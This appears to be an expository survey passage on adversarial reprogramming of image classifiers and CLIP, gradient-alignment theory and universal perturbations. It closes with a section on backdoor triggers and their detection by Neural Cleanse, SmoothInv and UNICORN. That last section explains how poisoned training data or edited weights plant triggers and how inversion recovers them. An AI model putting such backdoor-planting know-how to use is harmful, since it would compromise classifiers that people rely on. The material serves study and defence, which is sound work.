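With CLIP, researchers usually give each new class several short descriptions and combine their similarities to the image. In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that one visual program cannot serve every description. Their method, DVP, trains a separate program for each group of descriptions, such as those about shape or those about colour, and weights each description by how often it matches the class's images.

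On 11 tasks with 16 training images per class, the best version of DVP averaged 80.1 per cent accuracy with CLIP's ViT-B/16 network, compared with 67.0 per cent without trained programs. Taken alone, these results suggest that the programs add about 13 percentage points.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization*, found a much smaller effect with a better label mapping. Their method, RVP, trains one frame and a mapping that weights the descriptions and corrects for similarities between classes. They prove that the whole mapping reduces to a single linear classifier:

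class scores = v × Ŵ

where v is CLIP's numerical representation of the image with its frame, and Ŵ is a matrix computed once from the text descriptions and the learned weights. The frame itself does not reduce to a linear classifier, because it acts before CLIP's nonlinear image network.

RVP's average accuracy was 82.7 per cent with a trained frame and 78.0 per cent with a blank one. EuroSAT, where accuracy fell from 92.7 to 58.5 per cent, accounts for two-thirds of that difference. On the other ten tasks, the trained frame added 1.7 points on average, whereas DVP's programs added 9.6. Removing the correction between classes lowered RVP's accuracy as much as removing the frame did. An ordinary linear classifier trained together with a frame reached 76.3 per cent, less than RVP with a blank frame.

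Even the large loss on EuroSAT may be due more to the mapping than to the missing program. RVP's mapping has only 300 adjustable numbers for that task. YORO, which has a more flexible mapping and no trained program, reached 82.3 per cent there with ViT-B/32, usually the weaker network.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the same 11 tasks, using the version of DVP that both later papers chose for comparison:

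| CLIP image network | DVP, several programs | RVP, one program | YORO, no trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.8 | 73.0 | 76.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 81.2 |

YORO did best on three of the four networks. On a flower dataset it took 17 seconds to train, compared with about an hour for DVP.

### When the input deserves the credit

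A fixed, arbitrary label mapping gives the clearest evidence that the input program steers the classifier. If "ostrich" stands for a digit only because someone chose it in advance, the classifier should do little better than guess without a program. The 2018 digit results and the 82.4 per cent result on EuroSAT with a random mapping therefore show steering through the input. They don't show that a program is the best way to use the classifier for the new task.

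When the mapping is also trained on the new task, accuracy alone is weak evidence of how much the program contributes. Measuring that contribution requires a baseline that uses images of the same size, has no trained program, and fits an equally capable mapping to the classifier's responses. By this standard, the program does contribute to the house-number result, but most of DVP's apparent 13-point gain can't be clearly attributed to its programs.

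YORO needs the full list of scores, but many black-box classifiers return only a label. In that case, a mapping can only rename the classes that the classifier already predicts for the inputs, as in the example with vases and bees. Any further improvement has to come from changing the input.

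## Judging whether a shared pattern can work

Dividing the logit margin by the size of its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much a single input must change to alter the classifier's decision. A shared pattern has to work on many inputs, whose gradients may point in different directions. Zheng, Feng and colleagues extended the calculation to input programs in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021), and the same mathematics applies to any shared pattern.

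### The average gradient

Zheng and colleagues treat the loss as linear in the pattern. If gᵢ is the input gradient for input i and g is the average of these gradients, a pattern δ changes the average loss by about δ · g. When every value of the pattern can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best choice is −1 wherever g is positive and 1 wherever it is negative:

- best pattern: −sign(g)
- fall in the average loss: |g₁| + … + |g_d| = ‖g‖₁

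When the program is a frame around the new image, the values of g at the image's pixels count as zero, because the program cannot change those pixels. If the budget ε is measured in another norm, the fall is ε times the dual norm of g.

Moving every value by up to 1 is a large change, and the linear approximation can fail badly. In the three-weight classifier, an input with a score of 0 has a loss of 0.69 for class A. Its gradient is −0.5 times the weights, with an L1 norm of 1.75. Under the linear approximation, the pattern (1, −1, 1) would lower the loss by 1.75, which is impossible because the loss cannot be negative. The actual fall is 0.66. The approximation is more useful for showing that a shared pattern works better when the gradients agree and many values can be adjusted.

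Li and colleagues found that further training can lower the training loss without improving validation accuracy, so even a correct forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict a program's accuracy.

### Conflicting signs

To measure agreement between gradients, Zheng and colleagues define the alignment

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁)

Under the linear model, ‖gᵢ‖₁ is the fall in loss from the best change for input i alone. Alignment is therefore the fraction of this fall that remains when all inputs must use the same pattern.

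If two inputs have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average gradient is (1, 0). Its L1 norm is 1, while each input's gradient has an L1 norm of 2, so r = 0.5. Lowering the first value helps both inputs, but any change to the second value helps one input as much as it hurts the other.

These two gradients are orthogonal, but orthogonality does not guarantee that r is 1. In general, r is 1 exactly when no input value has a positive gradient for one input and a negative gradient for another. Zheng and colleagues state that orthogonal gradients are enough, and give (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) as an example, but r is 1 for that pair only because the gradients involve different input values.

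The mistake matters because they also expect alignment to be high in large images, where random gradients are nearly orthogonal. For n independent, normally distributed gradients, the alignment r is about 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so a thousand such gradients give an alignment of only 3.2 per cent.

### Fourteen attempts at reprogramming

Zheng and colleagues tested the model on 14 combinations of classifier and new task, using AlexNet, EfficientNet and a small convolutional network. They paired the first ten original classes with the ten new ones in order, optimised a frame on 5,000 images and measured the results on 1,000 others. The table shows 13 of the combinations, with figures in per cent.

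| Classifier | Trained on | New task | Accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | Chinese digits | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | MNIST | 90.6 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | MNIST | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | Chinese digits | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
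| Small network | MNIST | Chinese digits | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| AlexNet | Chinese digits | MNIST | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Small network | Chinese digits | MNIST | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
| AlexNet | Nothing | Chinese digits | 28.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| AlexNet | Nothing | MNIST | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| EfficientNet | Nothing | MNIST | 11.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| EfficientNet | Nothing | Chinese digits | 9.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

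Similarity between the old task and the new one did not help. Classifiers trained on photographs could be reprogrammed to recognise digits, but those trained on Chinese digits failed on Arabic ones. Accuracy without a program was between 2.5 and 14.3 per cent in all 14 cases and did not predict the outcome of reprogramming. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the classifier has learned a complicated function and the new task is simple. A large network trained on a small, easy dataset may have learned only a simple function.

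The size of the frame mattered less than one might expect from the model. On MNIST, shrinking the frame's outer width from 224 to 64 pixels removed 93 per cent of the adjustable positions and lowered accuracy from 90.1 to 76.5 per cent with AlexNet and from 90.6 to 70.6 per cent with EfficientNet.

Alignment after optimisation had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Alignment before optimisation had no significant correlation with accuracy, mainly because the two classifiers trained on Chinese digits started with about 92 per cent alignment and then failed. Without those two, the correlation across the remaining 11 rows of the table is about 0.87. But those two failures had surprised Zheng and colleagues and prompted the study, so a forecast that works only when they are excluded is not much use.

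### A measurement that comes too late

Matthias Englert and Ranko Lazić object in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that the correlation after optimisation is unsurprising and that it is unclear how to use it to predict success. Anyone who can measure this alignment already has a program and can test its accuracy directly.

High accuracy may be partly a cause of high alignment, rather than a result of it. Correctly classified images usually have small gradients. If only the misclassified images had gradients, and these were independent, alignment would be about 1 divided by the square root of the number of mistakes. At 98.1 per cent accuracy, 1,000 test images include 19 mistakes, which gives an alignment of 23 per cent, against a measured 21.1. At 19.1 per cent accuracy there are 809 mistakes, which gives 3.5 per cent, against a measured 4.8. This crude calculation fits less well between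 the extremes, giving 10 per cent instead of 18.8 for AlexNet on MNIST, but it shows that high accuracy could produce high alignment.

High alignment at the start can also be misleading. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives class A a probability of 99 per cent on every image of a new task, although half of them should be B. The gradient is 0.99 times the weights for images of B and −0.01 times the weights for images of A. Alignment is 98 per cent because nearly all the loss comes from classifying B as A. The best pattern moves every probability to 50 per cent. The gradients then cancel and alignment falls to zero, but the classifier still cannot tell the classes apart. Something similar may explain the two 92 per cent figures, since Zheng and colleagues found that classifiers often put nearly all the images into one or a few classes before optimisation.

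In *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?*, Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2024) predicted whether a program would beat linear probing, which trains a new linear classifier on the network's internal features. Their score does not need a finished program. It compares how well such a classifier could account for the labels with and without a simulated program. One version of the simulated program follows the sign of the average gradient, as in Zheng and colleagues' model, and another is random noise.

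Across 12 datasets and five networks, the gradient version correctly predicted whether an input program or linear probing would do better in 46 of 60 cases. Using random noise gave the correct prediction in 44, so the gradient added little. On one dataset, the gradient version took 27 seconds, compared with 2,370 for linear probing. The forecast covers only which method will do better, so a program expected to beat linear probing may still be inaccurate.

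### Moving every input or sorting them

Alignment does not show whether a shared pattern moves all the inputs in the same direction or sorts them into new classes. In a linear classifier, a shared pattern adds the same constant to every input's score, so it moves them all in the same direction.

Suppose four inputs have scores of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, where a positive score means A. A pattern that adds 0.45 to each score moves all four into A. With the weights of the three-weight classifier, this requires an L-infinity budget of 0.13. But if the goal is only to change outputs, the same pattern succeeds on two of the four, since the other two were already in A. No pattern can change more than half the outputs of a two-class linear classifier that assigns inputs to both classes equally often.

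Having many classes removes this limit. If 1,000 classes are equally common, a pattern that sends every input to one of them changes 99.9 per cent of the outputs. This may help explain why the patterns found by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues moved most images into a few dominant classes. They themselves suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images.

Now suppose a new task puts the first and third inputs in one class and the second and fourth in another. Adding a constant has the same effect as changing the bias. It moves the cut between the classes but leaves the scores in the same order, so at least one of the four inputs must be misclassified. More classes do not help, because if one image favours B over A more strongly than another, it does so with every program.

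### Silencing the unhelpful units

In a nonlinear network, changing a bias can do more than move the final cut. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a sufficiently negative bias switches it off. Consider an invented network with three such units:

output = max(x₁, 0) − max(−x₂, 0) − max(2x₃, 0)

The new task has a positive class at (1, 1, 1) and a negative class at (−1, −1, −1). The network outputs −1 for both, because the third unit responds to the positive class and lowers the output. Adding the program (0, 0, −1) changes the inputs to (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, −2). The third unit now responds to neither class, and the outputs are 1 and −1, as required.

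When the weights are random, each unit depends on every input value, and a change meant for one unit affects the others. Englert and Lazić prove that a suitable program still exists if the network has two layers and no more units than input values. For a given task, about half the units are helpful and half unhelpful. The program has to leave the input of each helpful unit unchanged and lower the input of each unhelpful unit by a fixed amount. This gives one linear equation per unit, and the program has at least as many unknown values as there are equations.

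Their theorem covers tasks in which the two classes are centred on opposite corners of a hypercube. Noise flips the sign of each input value with probability ½ − τ, so at τ = 0.1 an average of 40 per cent of the values have the wrong sign. As the number of input values grows, the expected accuracy approaches 100 per cent, provided the noise and scale of the task stay within certain limits. When there are far fewer units than input values, the program's typical size is about 1 per value, so it is not faint. The proof obtains the program by solving the equations directly and does not establish whether a gradient search would find one.

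In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a network with one hidden layer of random weights can approximate any continuous function if the bias of every hidden unit can be set freely. Their proof also switches off unwanted units, but it needs an extremely wide layer, whereas Englert and Lazić need a narrow one.

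Because of this difference, the result does not carry over to shared patterns. In one experiment, Williams and colleagues used the same random weights for seven image tasks and learned a separate set of 32,000 biases for each. On most tasks the network did about as well as one with fully trained weights. Each input image had only 784 values, so a pattern added to it could not have set all 32,000 biases independently.

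### How training can prevent reprogramming

Englert and Lazić also prove that some training makes reprogramming fail. They consider a two-layer ReLU network trained indefinitely, in infinitely small steps, on two classes that are easy to separate. Images of the same class have positive dot products with each other, while images of different classes have dot products of zero or less. Whatever the number of units, the weights of each one approach one of two directions, v₊ or v₋, or become negligible compared with the rest. The trained network then behaves like

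output = max(v₊ · x, 0) − max(v₋ · x, 0)

Suppose the positive class of the new task usually has a larger dot product with v₋ than with v₊, and the negative class has the reverse. The proof considers any program p:

1. If p · v₋ is at least as large as p · v₊, the output can be positive only for an input that already had the larger dot product with v₊.
2. Few inputs in the new positive class meet this condition, so the network gets most of that class wrong.
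3. If p · v₊ is larger, the same reasoning applies to the new negative class.

Every program therefore fails on nearly all of one class. The accuracy is at most

½ + ½ × exp(−2dτ²c²)

where c is the cosine of the angle between v₊ − v₋ and the axis joining the new classes. With 784 input values, τ = 0.1 and c = −0.5, the limit is 51 per cent.

The result depends on the label mapping. Swapping the labels of the two new classes changes the sign of c, and the theorem then sets no limit. The theorem rules out success when the mapping is chosen in advance and c turns out to have the wrong sign, but someone who can see the new task first may reverse the mapping.

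The failure described by the theorem resembles those Zheng and colleagues saw with classifiers trained on Chinese digits. The theorem does not cover those classifiers, because they had ten classes and were trained for only ten passes. Englert and Lazić leave it to later experiments to show that long training causes such failures in practice.

### Why untrained networks seemed to fail

The proof for random weights appears to conflict with the poor results for untrained networks in the table above. Elsayed and colleagues got similarly poor results in 2018, except with ResNet-50 V2, and suggested that badly scaled weights might be the cause.

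Englert and Lazić followed up this idea by looking at batch normalisation layers, which shift and scale the network's internal values using a mean and variance recorded during training. In an untrained network, these default to 0 and 1, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 random-noise images through each network to record more suitable values, then kept everything fixed while they optimised a program.

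They combined program and digit either with the usual frame or by blending them, so that the enlarged digit made up 4.6 per cent of each pixel value and the program the rest. The table gives accuracy on MNIST in per cent. The results with default settings and with trained networks come from Elsayed and colleagues. The other two columns are averages over five random networks, and their frame results are for digits about 15 per cent as wide as the frame.

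| Network | Untrained, default, frame | Untrained, normalised, frame | Untrained, normalised, blend | Trained on ImageNet, frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.4 | 78.2 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 93.3 | 76.1 | 88.8 | 95.0 |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 17.6 | 79.1 | 90.9 | 96.6 |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 10.3 | 29.9 | 72.0 | 95.3 |

The contrast is even greater with Zheng and colleagues, whose untrained EfficientNet reached 11.8 per cent on MNIST, while Englert and Lazić's EfficientNet-B0 averaged 88.9 per cent with a frame. Normalisation probably explains much of the difference, though the two groups also used different searches and numbers of training images. Normalisation cannot explain the failures of untrained AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation layers, and it did not help ResNet-50 V2, which had done better with the default settings.

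Some failures came from the search for a program. With the original ResNet-50 and a frame, accuracy averaged 63.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 30.9 points. Englert and Lazić found that such wide variation arose because some runs produced a working program and others produced nothing useful. A single failed search is therefore poor evidence that no program exists.

Training on ImageNet still gave the best results, and harder tasks left more room for improvement. With the same blend, accuracy across six untrained networks ranged from 69.8 to 77.2 per cent on images of clothing and from 42.9 to 75.6 per cent on handwritten Japanese characters. An untrained network has learned no features from data, so the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues cannot fully explain why reprogramming works.

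### Boundaries that share directions

Disruptive patterns have a different explanation, based on the shape of the boundaries between classes. The smallest change that alters an image's class points straight at the nearest boundary. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared these directions across many images on CaffeNet and found that they lie mostly in a small part of the input space. A random combination of the 100 leading directions, scaled to an L2 norm of 2,000, changed nearly 38 per cent of outputs, while an unrestricted random pattern changed about 10 per cent.

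A random direction in a space of m dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√m along any one direction, so a random pattern must be about √m times as long as the smallest sufficient change. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √m is about 388. If the important directions fill only 100 dimensions, a random pattern within those dimensions must be about 10 times as long.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a theorem about flat boundaries. If every image is at distance 1 from its boundary and the directions to the boundary all lie in m dimensions, some pattern of length √(em)/δ works on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images. With 100 dimensions and a target of 80 per cent, this length is about 82. The theorem also assumes that the pattern can be added to some images and subtracted from others, which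 a single shared pattern does not allow. Since deep networks typically need more dimensions than they have classes, the paper concludes that flat boundaries cannot fully explain why small patterns work.

Curved boundaries can let a shared pattern work even when the images' gradients cancel. For example, suppose two images are each at distance 1 from their boundary, which is to the right of one and to the left of the other. Their gradients are opposite, so the average gradient and the alignment are both zero. If the boundaries are flat and vertical, moving up never reaches either of them. If each boundary is instead part of a circle of radius 5 that curves around its image, moving up by 3 reaches both. Moving down by 3 does too, so the sign of the pattern no longer matters. The first-order model misses this because it uses only the gradients at the starting images.

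The theorem for curved boundaries assumes that, for most images, the boundary curves towards the image in the same set of directions. With 100 such directions and circles of radius 5, it guarantees that some pattern of length 5.3 works on 80 per cent of images. The guaranteed length in the flat case is 82.

To test this, the 2017 study used 100 images to find the directions in which the decision boundaries of LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, curve most strongly. Random combinations of these directions changed the output on nearly 85 per cent of new images, about as many as the older method of adding up single-image changes. They were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to mislead the network on most images. Random combinations of the directions pointing straight at the boundaries changed the output on fewer images, which supports the idea that curvature matters. The older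 method's patterns also follow strongly curved directions, although the method does not search for them.

LeNet shared some of its curved directions with another network, which may help explain why patterns transfer. The number of such directions may also explain why retraining gives limited protection. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F with ten patterns in 2016, a newly computed pattern could change 76.2 per cent of its outputs, down from 93.7 per cent. After a second round with new patterns, the figure was 80.0 per cent.

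## Telling a planted trigger from one the classifier already had

Someone who downloads a classifier and finds a small pattern that sends most images to one class needs other evidence to tell whether the pattern was planted. Ordinary training also leaves classifiers open to patterns that work across many images, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed with universal perturbations.

### How a backdoor gets in

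An attacker who controls the training data plants a trigger by adding it to some of the images and usually mislabelling them as the target class. The classifier learns to use any feature that helps predict the label, so it learns the trigger as another sign of that class. An attacker who has the trained weights can instead alter them directly and then distribute the classifier.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal either kind of tampering. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues backdoored four image classifiers to test their detection method. The triggers worked on at least 97 per cent of images, but accuracy on images without the trigger fell by only 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

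### The same equation at test time

Suppose a patch has mask m and pattern p, and the target class is t. The patch works if, for most inputs x,

f((1 − m) × x + m × p) = t

The equation includes the classifier f as it now stands but not how its weights were produced, so it is the same for a planted trigger and a found one. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) points out that an image with a planted trigger also fits the definition of an adversarial example, with a budget equal to the trigger's size. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial changes from planted triggers by saying that an adversarial change works on one image and fails on others. This is true of most single-image attacks but not of patterns shared across images.

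The differences lie in what each kind of trigger requires and in how it behaves elsewhere:

| | Planted trigger | Found trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training data or weights beforehand, then the inputs | Gradients or queries, usually some sample images, then the inputs |
| Choice of pattern | Almost free | Dictated by the classifier |
| Size | Can be a single pixel | Usually larger |
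| Effect on clean classifiers | Usually none | Often works on some of them |

A planted trigger can be much smaller than one the classifier already had. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) tested backdoored ImageNet classifiers in which a planted trigger of nine pixels worked on 99.3 per cent of images and one of a single pixel worked on 79.7 per cent. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues) searched a clean ImageNet classifier for triggers that would make it classify images of one class as another. These triggers needed 432 to 822 pixels to reach success rates of 54 to 72 per cent, even though each had to work on only one starting class.

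### What the pattern does to a clean classifier

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, classify triggers by their effect on a classifier trained on clean data. A positive trigger moves the input towards the target class, a negative trigger moves it away, and a neutral trigger leaves the prediction unaffected. With the three-weight classifier and class A as the target, examples are:

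- positive: (0.06, −0.06, 0.06), which raises the score by 0.21
- neutral: (0.03, 0.06, 0), which raises it by 0.06 through the first weight and lowers it by 0.06 through the second
- negative: (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06), which lowers it by 0.21

Only positive triggers work on a clean classifier, so someone searching one looks for those. Huang and colleagues say that most planted triggers are neutral. A checkerboard in the corner of a photograph, for example, will not make a clean classifier mistake a dog for a cat. They consider negative triggers a poor choice for an attacker, because the classifier would have to learn to associate the target class with a pattern that normally makes that class less likely.

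If a pattern controls the suspect classifier but does nothing to several clean classifiers trained for the same task, tampering is the likelier explanation. This test is not conclusive, because some triggers that were found rather than planted also fail to transfer. An attacker can also plant a positive trigger, as Huang and colleagues did, which may have some effect on clean classifiers. The more common obstacle is having no clean classifier to compare with the suspect one.

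### Searching every class for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse needs only the suspect classifier and some correctly labelled images. It relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut into its target class. If a planted trigger covers 16 pixels and works on every image, then 16 pixels are enough to reach that class from anywhere, whereas other classes should require much larger changes. The method looks for this difference by trigger inversion:

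1. Pick a class t and treat it as the possible target.
2. Search for a mask and a pattern that minimise the average loss for class t plus λ × ‖m‖₁. Mask values run from 0, which keeps the original pixel, to 1, which replaces it, so ‖m‖₁ measures how much of the image the trigger overwrites.
3. Adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still sends more than 99 per cent of the images to t.
4. Repeat for every class and record the mask sizes.
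5. Flag any class whose mask is abnormally small.

Step 5 uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The score of a class is

|mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed sizes, the factor 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

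Here is an invented example with ten classes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 52 | 47 | 60 | 12 | 55 | 49 | 58 | 63 | 45 | 50 |
| Distance from median | 1 | 4 | 9 | 39 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Score | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.21 | 5.26 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The median size is 51 and the MAD is 5, so each distance from the median is divided by 7.41. Only class 3 has a result above 2. The standard deviation would work less well here because the small mask would inflate it.

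The score depends as much on the other classes as on the suspicious one. Suppose class 3 still has a mask of 12, but the others have masks of 20, 31, 38, 47, 55, 66, 74, 88 and 95. The median is again 51, but the MAD rises to 21.5 and the score of class 3 falls to 1.22, so Neural Cleanse would miss the same trigger.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored classifiers, four of their own and two from earlier work. Each had a class that scored above 3, while all classes in the clean versions scored below 2. The method always flagged the true target class, but it also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a face classifier with 1,283 classes and one in another with 2,622. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Stopping most of the searches early cut the time to 1.3 hours and the number of wrongly flagged classes to 9.

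### What the search recovers

The recovered trigger can differ from the one the attacker planted. In the four classifiers backdoored through their training data, it appeared in the same place as the original but was somewhat smaller. On MNIST, for instance, the mask size was 12 instead of 16. The other two classifiers were backdoored by an attack whose trigger is designed to excite particular units inside the network. Their recovered triggers appeared elsewhere in the image and had mask sizes of 311 and 574, compared with 3,481 and 3,598 for the originals.

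Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a recovered trigger can differ from the planted one: the classifier may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the search removes unnecessary pixels. The recovered patterns still seem to use the planted backdoor instead of some unrelated weakness. On MNIST, the units most involved in the backdoor had an average activation of 1.19 on clean images, 4.20 with the recovered trigger and 4.74 with the original.

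### Better searches

A mask is awkward to optimise because its effect depends on the pattern it multiplies. Tao and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse tends to settle on masks with many small values that it cannot remove without making the trigger less successful. Their search uses no mask and gives each pixel value two variables, one for increasing it and one for decreasing it. It penalises both through a curve that is flat near zero change, so a pixel can end up unchanged or almost unchanged.

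On eight pairs of classes in a clean ImageNet classifier, their triggers changed about 580 pixels on average and succeeded on 62 per cent of new images. Triggers from Neural Cleanse changed about 26,500 pixels, roughly half the image, and succeeded on 42 per cent. The gain in detection was smaller, as replacing the search in a leading backdoor scanner with theirs raised its accuracy by 2 per cent, from close to 90 per cent.

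Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern and, according to *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023), may barely update it. *Universal Soldier* instead starts from a targeted universal perturbation, computed by adding up single-image changes, and then refines it with a mask. Xu and colleagues reason that a universal perturbation for a backdoored classifier will tend to follow the shortcut. Their method used 300 CIFAR-10 images, while Neural Cleanse had the whole training set.

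*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* introduces SmoothInv, which needs only one image. It makes many noisy copies of the image, averages the classifier's probabilities over them, and follows the gradient of that average towards a class. The noise suppresses the erratic parts of the gradient, so the rest shows features that the classifier strongly associates with the class, including any trigger. The table gives the percentage of other images on which the recovered patterns worked.

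| Planted trigger | Planted trigger itself | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues | Gradient search without noise | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, 1,126 pixels | 100.0 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 36.0 | 88.0 |
| Square, 900 pixels | 54.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 54.0 | 88.2 |
| Nine pixels | 99.3 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 84.1 | 99.5 |
| One pixel | 79.7 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because they are designed for a set of images but were given only one. SmoothInv's patterns could also be larger than the planted trigger, with an L2 budget of 5 or 10. The single-pixel trigger changed an image by only about 1 on average, so exceeding its success rate means little.

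SmoothInv sets the same limit on trigger size for every class, so Sun and Kolter cannot use it to look for an unusually small trigger. They instead check whether a pattern fitted to one image also works on others. In all four classifiers, only patterns for the backdoor's target class did.

### Triggers that are not patches

An attacker can use a colour filter or a slight warp of the whole image as a trigger. Suppose the filter multiplies every pixel value by 0.8. Neural Cleanse can represent this exactly, with a black pattern and a mask of 0.2 everywhere. But on a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image that mask has a size of 205, so the target class would look harder to reach than a typical clean one. No fixed mask and pattern can reproduce a warp, because a warp's effect on each pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels.

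*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for a transformation as well as a mask and pattern. One small network converts the image into another representation, where the mask and pattern are applied, and a second network converts the result back. Without a trigger, the two networks together must return the image almost unchanged. The mask must cover at most a tenth of the representation, and the altered image must resemble the original.

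With so much freedom, the search could produce a transformation that has nothing to do with the backdoor. To guard against this, a further condition requires a small part of the classifier's internal values to determine the output, whatever the rest of the image contributes. Without this condition, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94.3 to 64.6 per cent on one network.

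The table shows how many backdoored classifiers each method detected in the three papers' own tests.

| Tests by | Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (UNICORN) | Patch | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wang and colleagues (UNICORN) | Colour filter | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wang and colleagues (UNICORN) | Warping | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Xu and colleagues | Patch, CIFAR-10 | 93 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
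| Xu and colleagues | Patch, ten ImageNet classes | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Xu and colleagues | Different pattern for each image | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Tao and colleagues | Warping | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The newer methods improve little on Neural Cleanse for patch triggers when enough images are available. They do better on other kinds of trigger, though Neural Cleanse's score of 0 out of 15 may exaggerate the difference. The masks it recovered in that test had an average size of 0.0, which suggests that its search had collapsed.

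Tao and colleagues detected warping triggers without modelling the warp. They inspected the classifiers and found that training had also taught the classifiers to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. A backdoor may therefore be easy to set off with a different trigger even when the attacker's own is hard to reconstruct. By contrast, SmoothInv does not work for warps or filters.

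### Small triggers in clean classifiers

Trigger inversion relies on clean classes being hard to reach, which is not always true. Tao and colleagues found a 39-pixel trigger that made a clean CIFAR-10 classifier label 83 per cent of aeroplanes as dogs. They attribute such natural triggers to accidents in the training data. For example, if one person in a collection of faces always wears the same unusual glasses, the glasses may become a trigger for that person's class. A search can also pick up a real feature of the class, such as the wings of an aeroplane.

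In the example with ten classes, a clean class with a mask of 35 instead of 12 would score 2.16, enough for a false alarm. When there are many classes, chance alone can produce false alarms. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of clean classes would fall below the threshold, or 29 out of 1,283, which is close to the 23 clean classes flagged in the face classifier. But no classes were flagged in the clean version of that classifier, so the normal distribution cannot be the full explanation.

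Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged one of 20 clean classifiers in the UNICORN tests and none of 50 in the CIFAR-10 tests by Xu and colleagues. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 20 would be a problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 classifiers have a backdoor, and a method catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag about 59 classifiers, about 50 of them clean.

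A small natural trigger is a false alarm if the user only wants to know whether someone tampered with the classifier, but anyone who finds the trigger can still use it. Tao and colleagues retrained a house-number classifier on images carrying triggers they had found for it. Afterwards, the smallest triggers they could find averaged 83 pixels, up from 33, and accuracy fell by one point.

### Several triggers for one backdoor

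A planted backdoor also lets people who have never seen the trigger attack the classifier. Sun and colleagues added a denoising network and random noise to backdoored classifiers, then computed large adversarial changes to images. Patches of colour appeared in the resulting images, often in the colours of the planted trigger. A person then cropped a suspicious patch, or copied its colour into a plain square, and used the result as a new trigger.

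The best alternative beat the original on all six ImageNet classifiers, each of which had two or five classes:

| Backdoor method | Classes | Planted trigger (%) | Alternative trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 2 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| BadNet | 5 | 72.6 | 89.2 |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Clean label | 5 | 59.0 | 67.9 |

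Patches cropped at random from the same images worked only 8 to 20 per cent of the time, so the person's choice mattered. The planted triggers with five classes were fairly weak, which made them easier to outperform.

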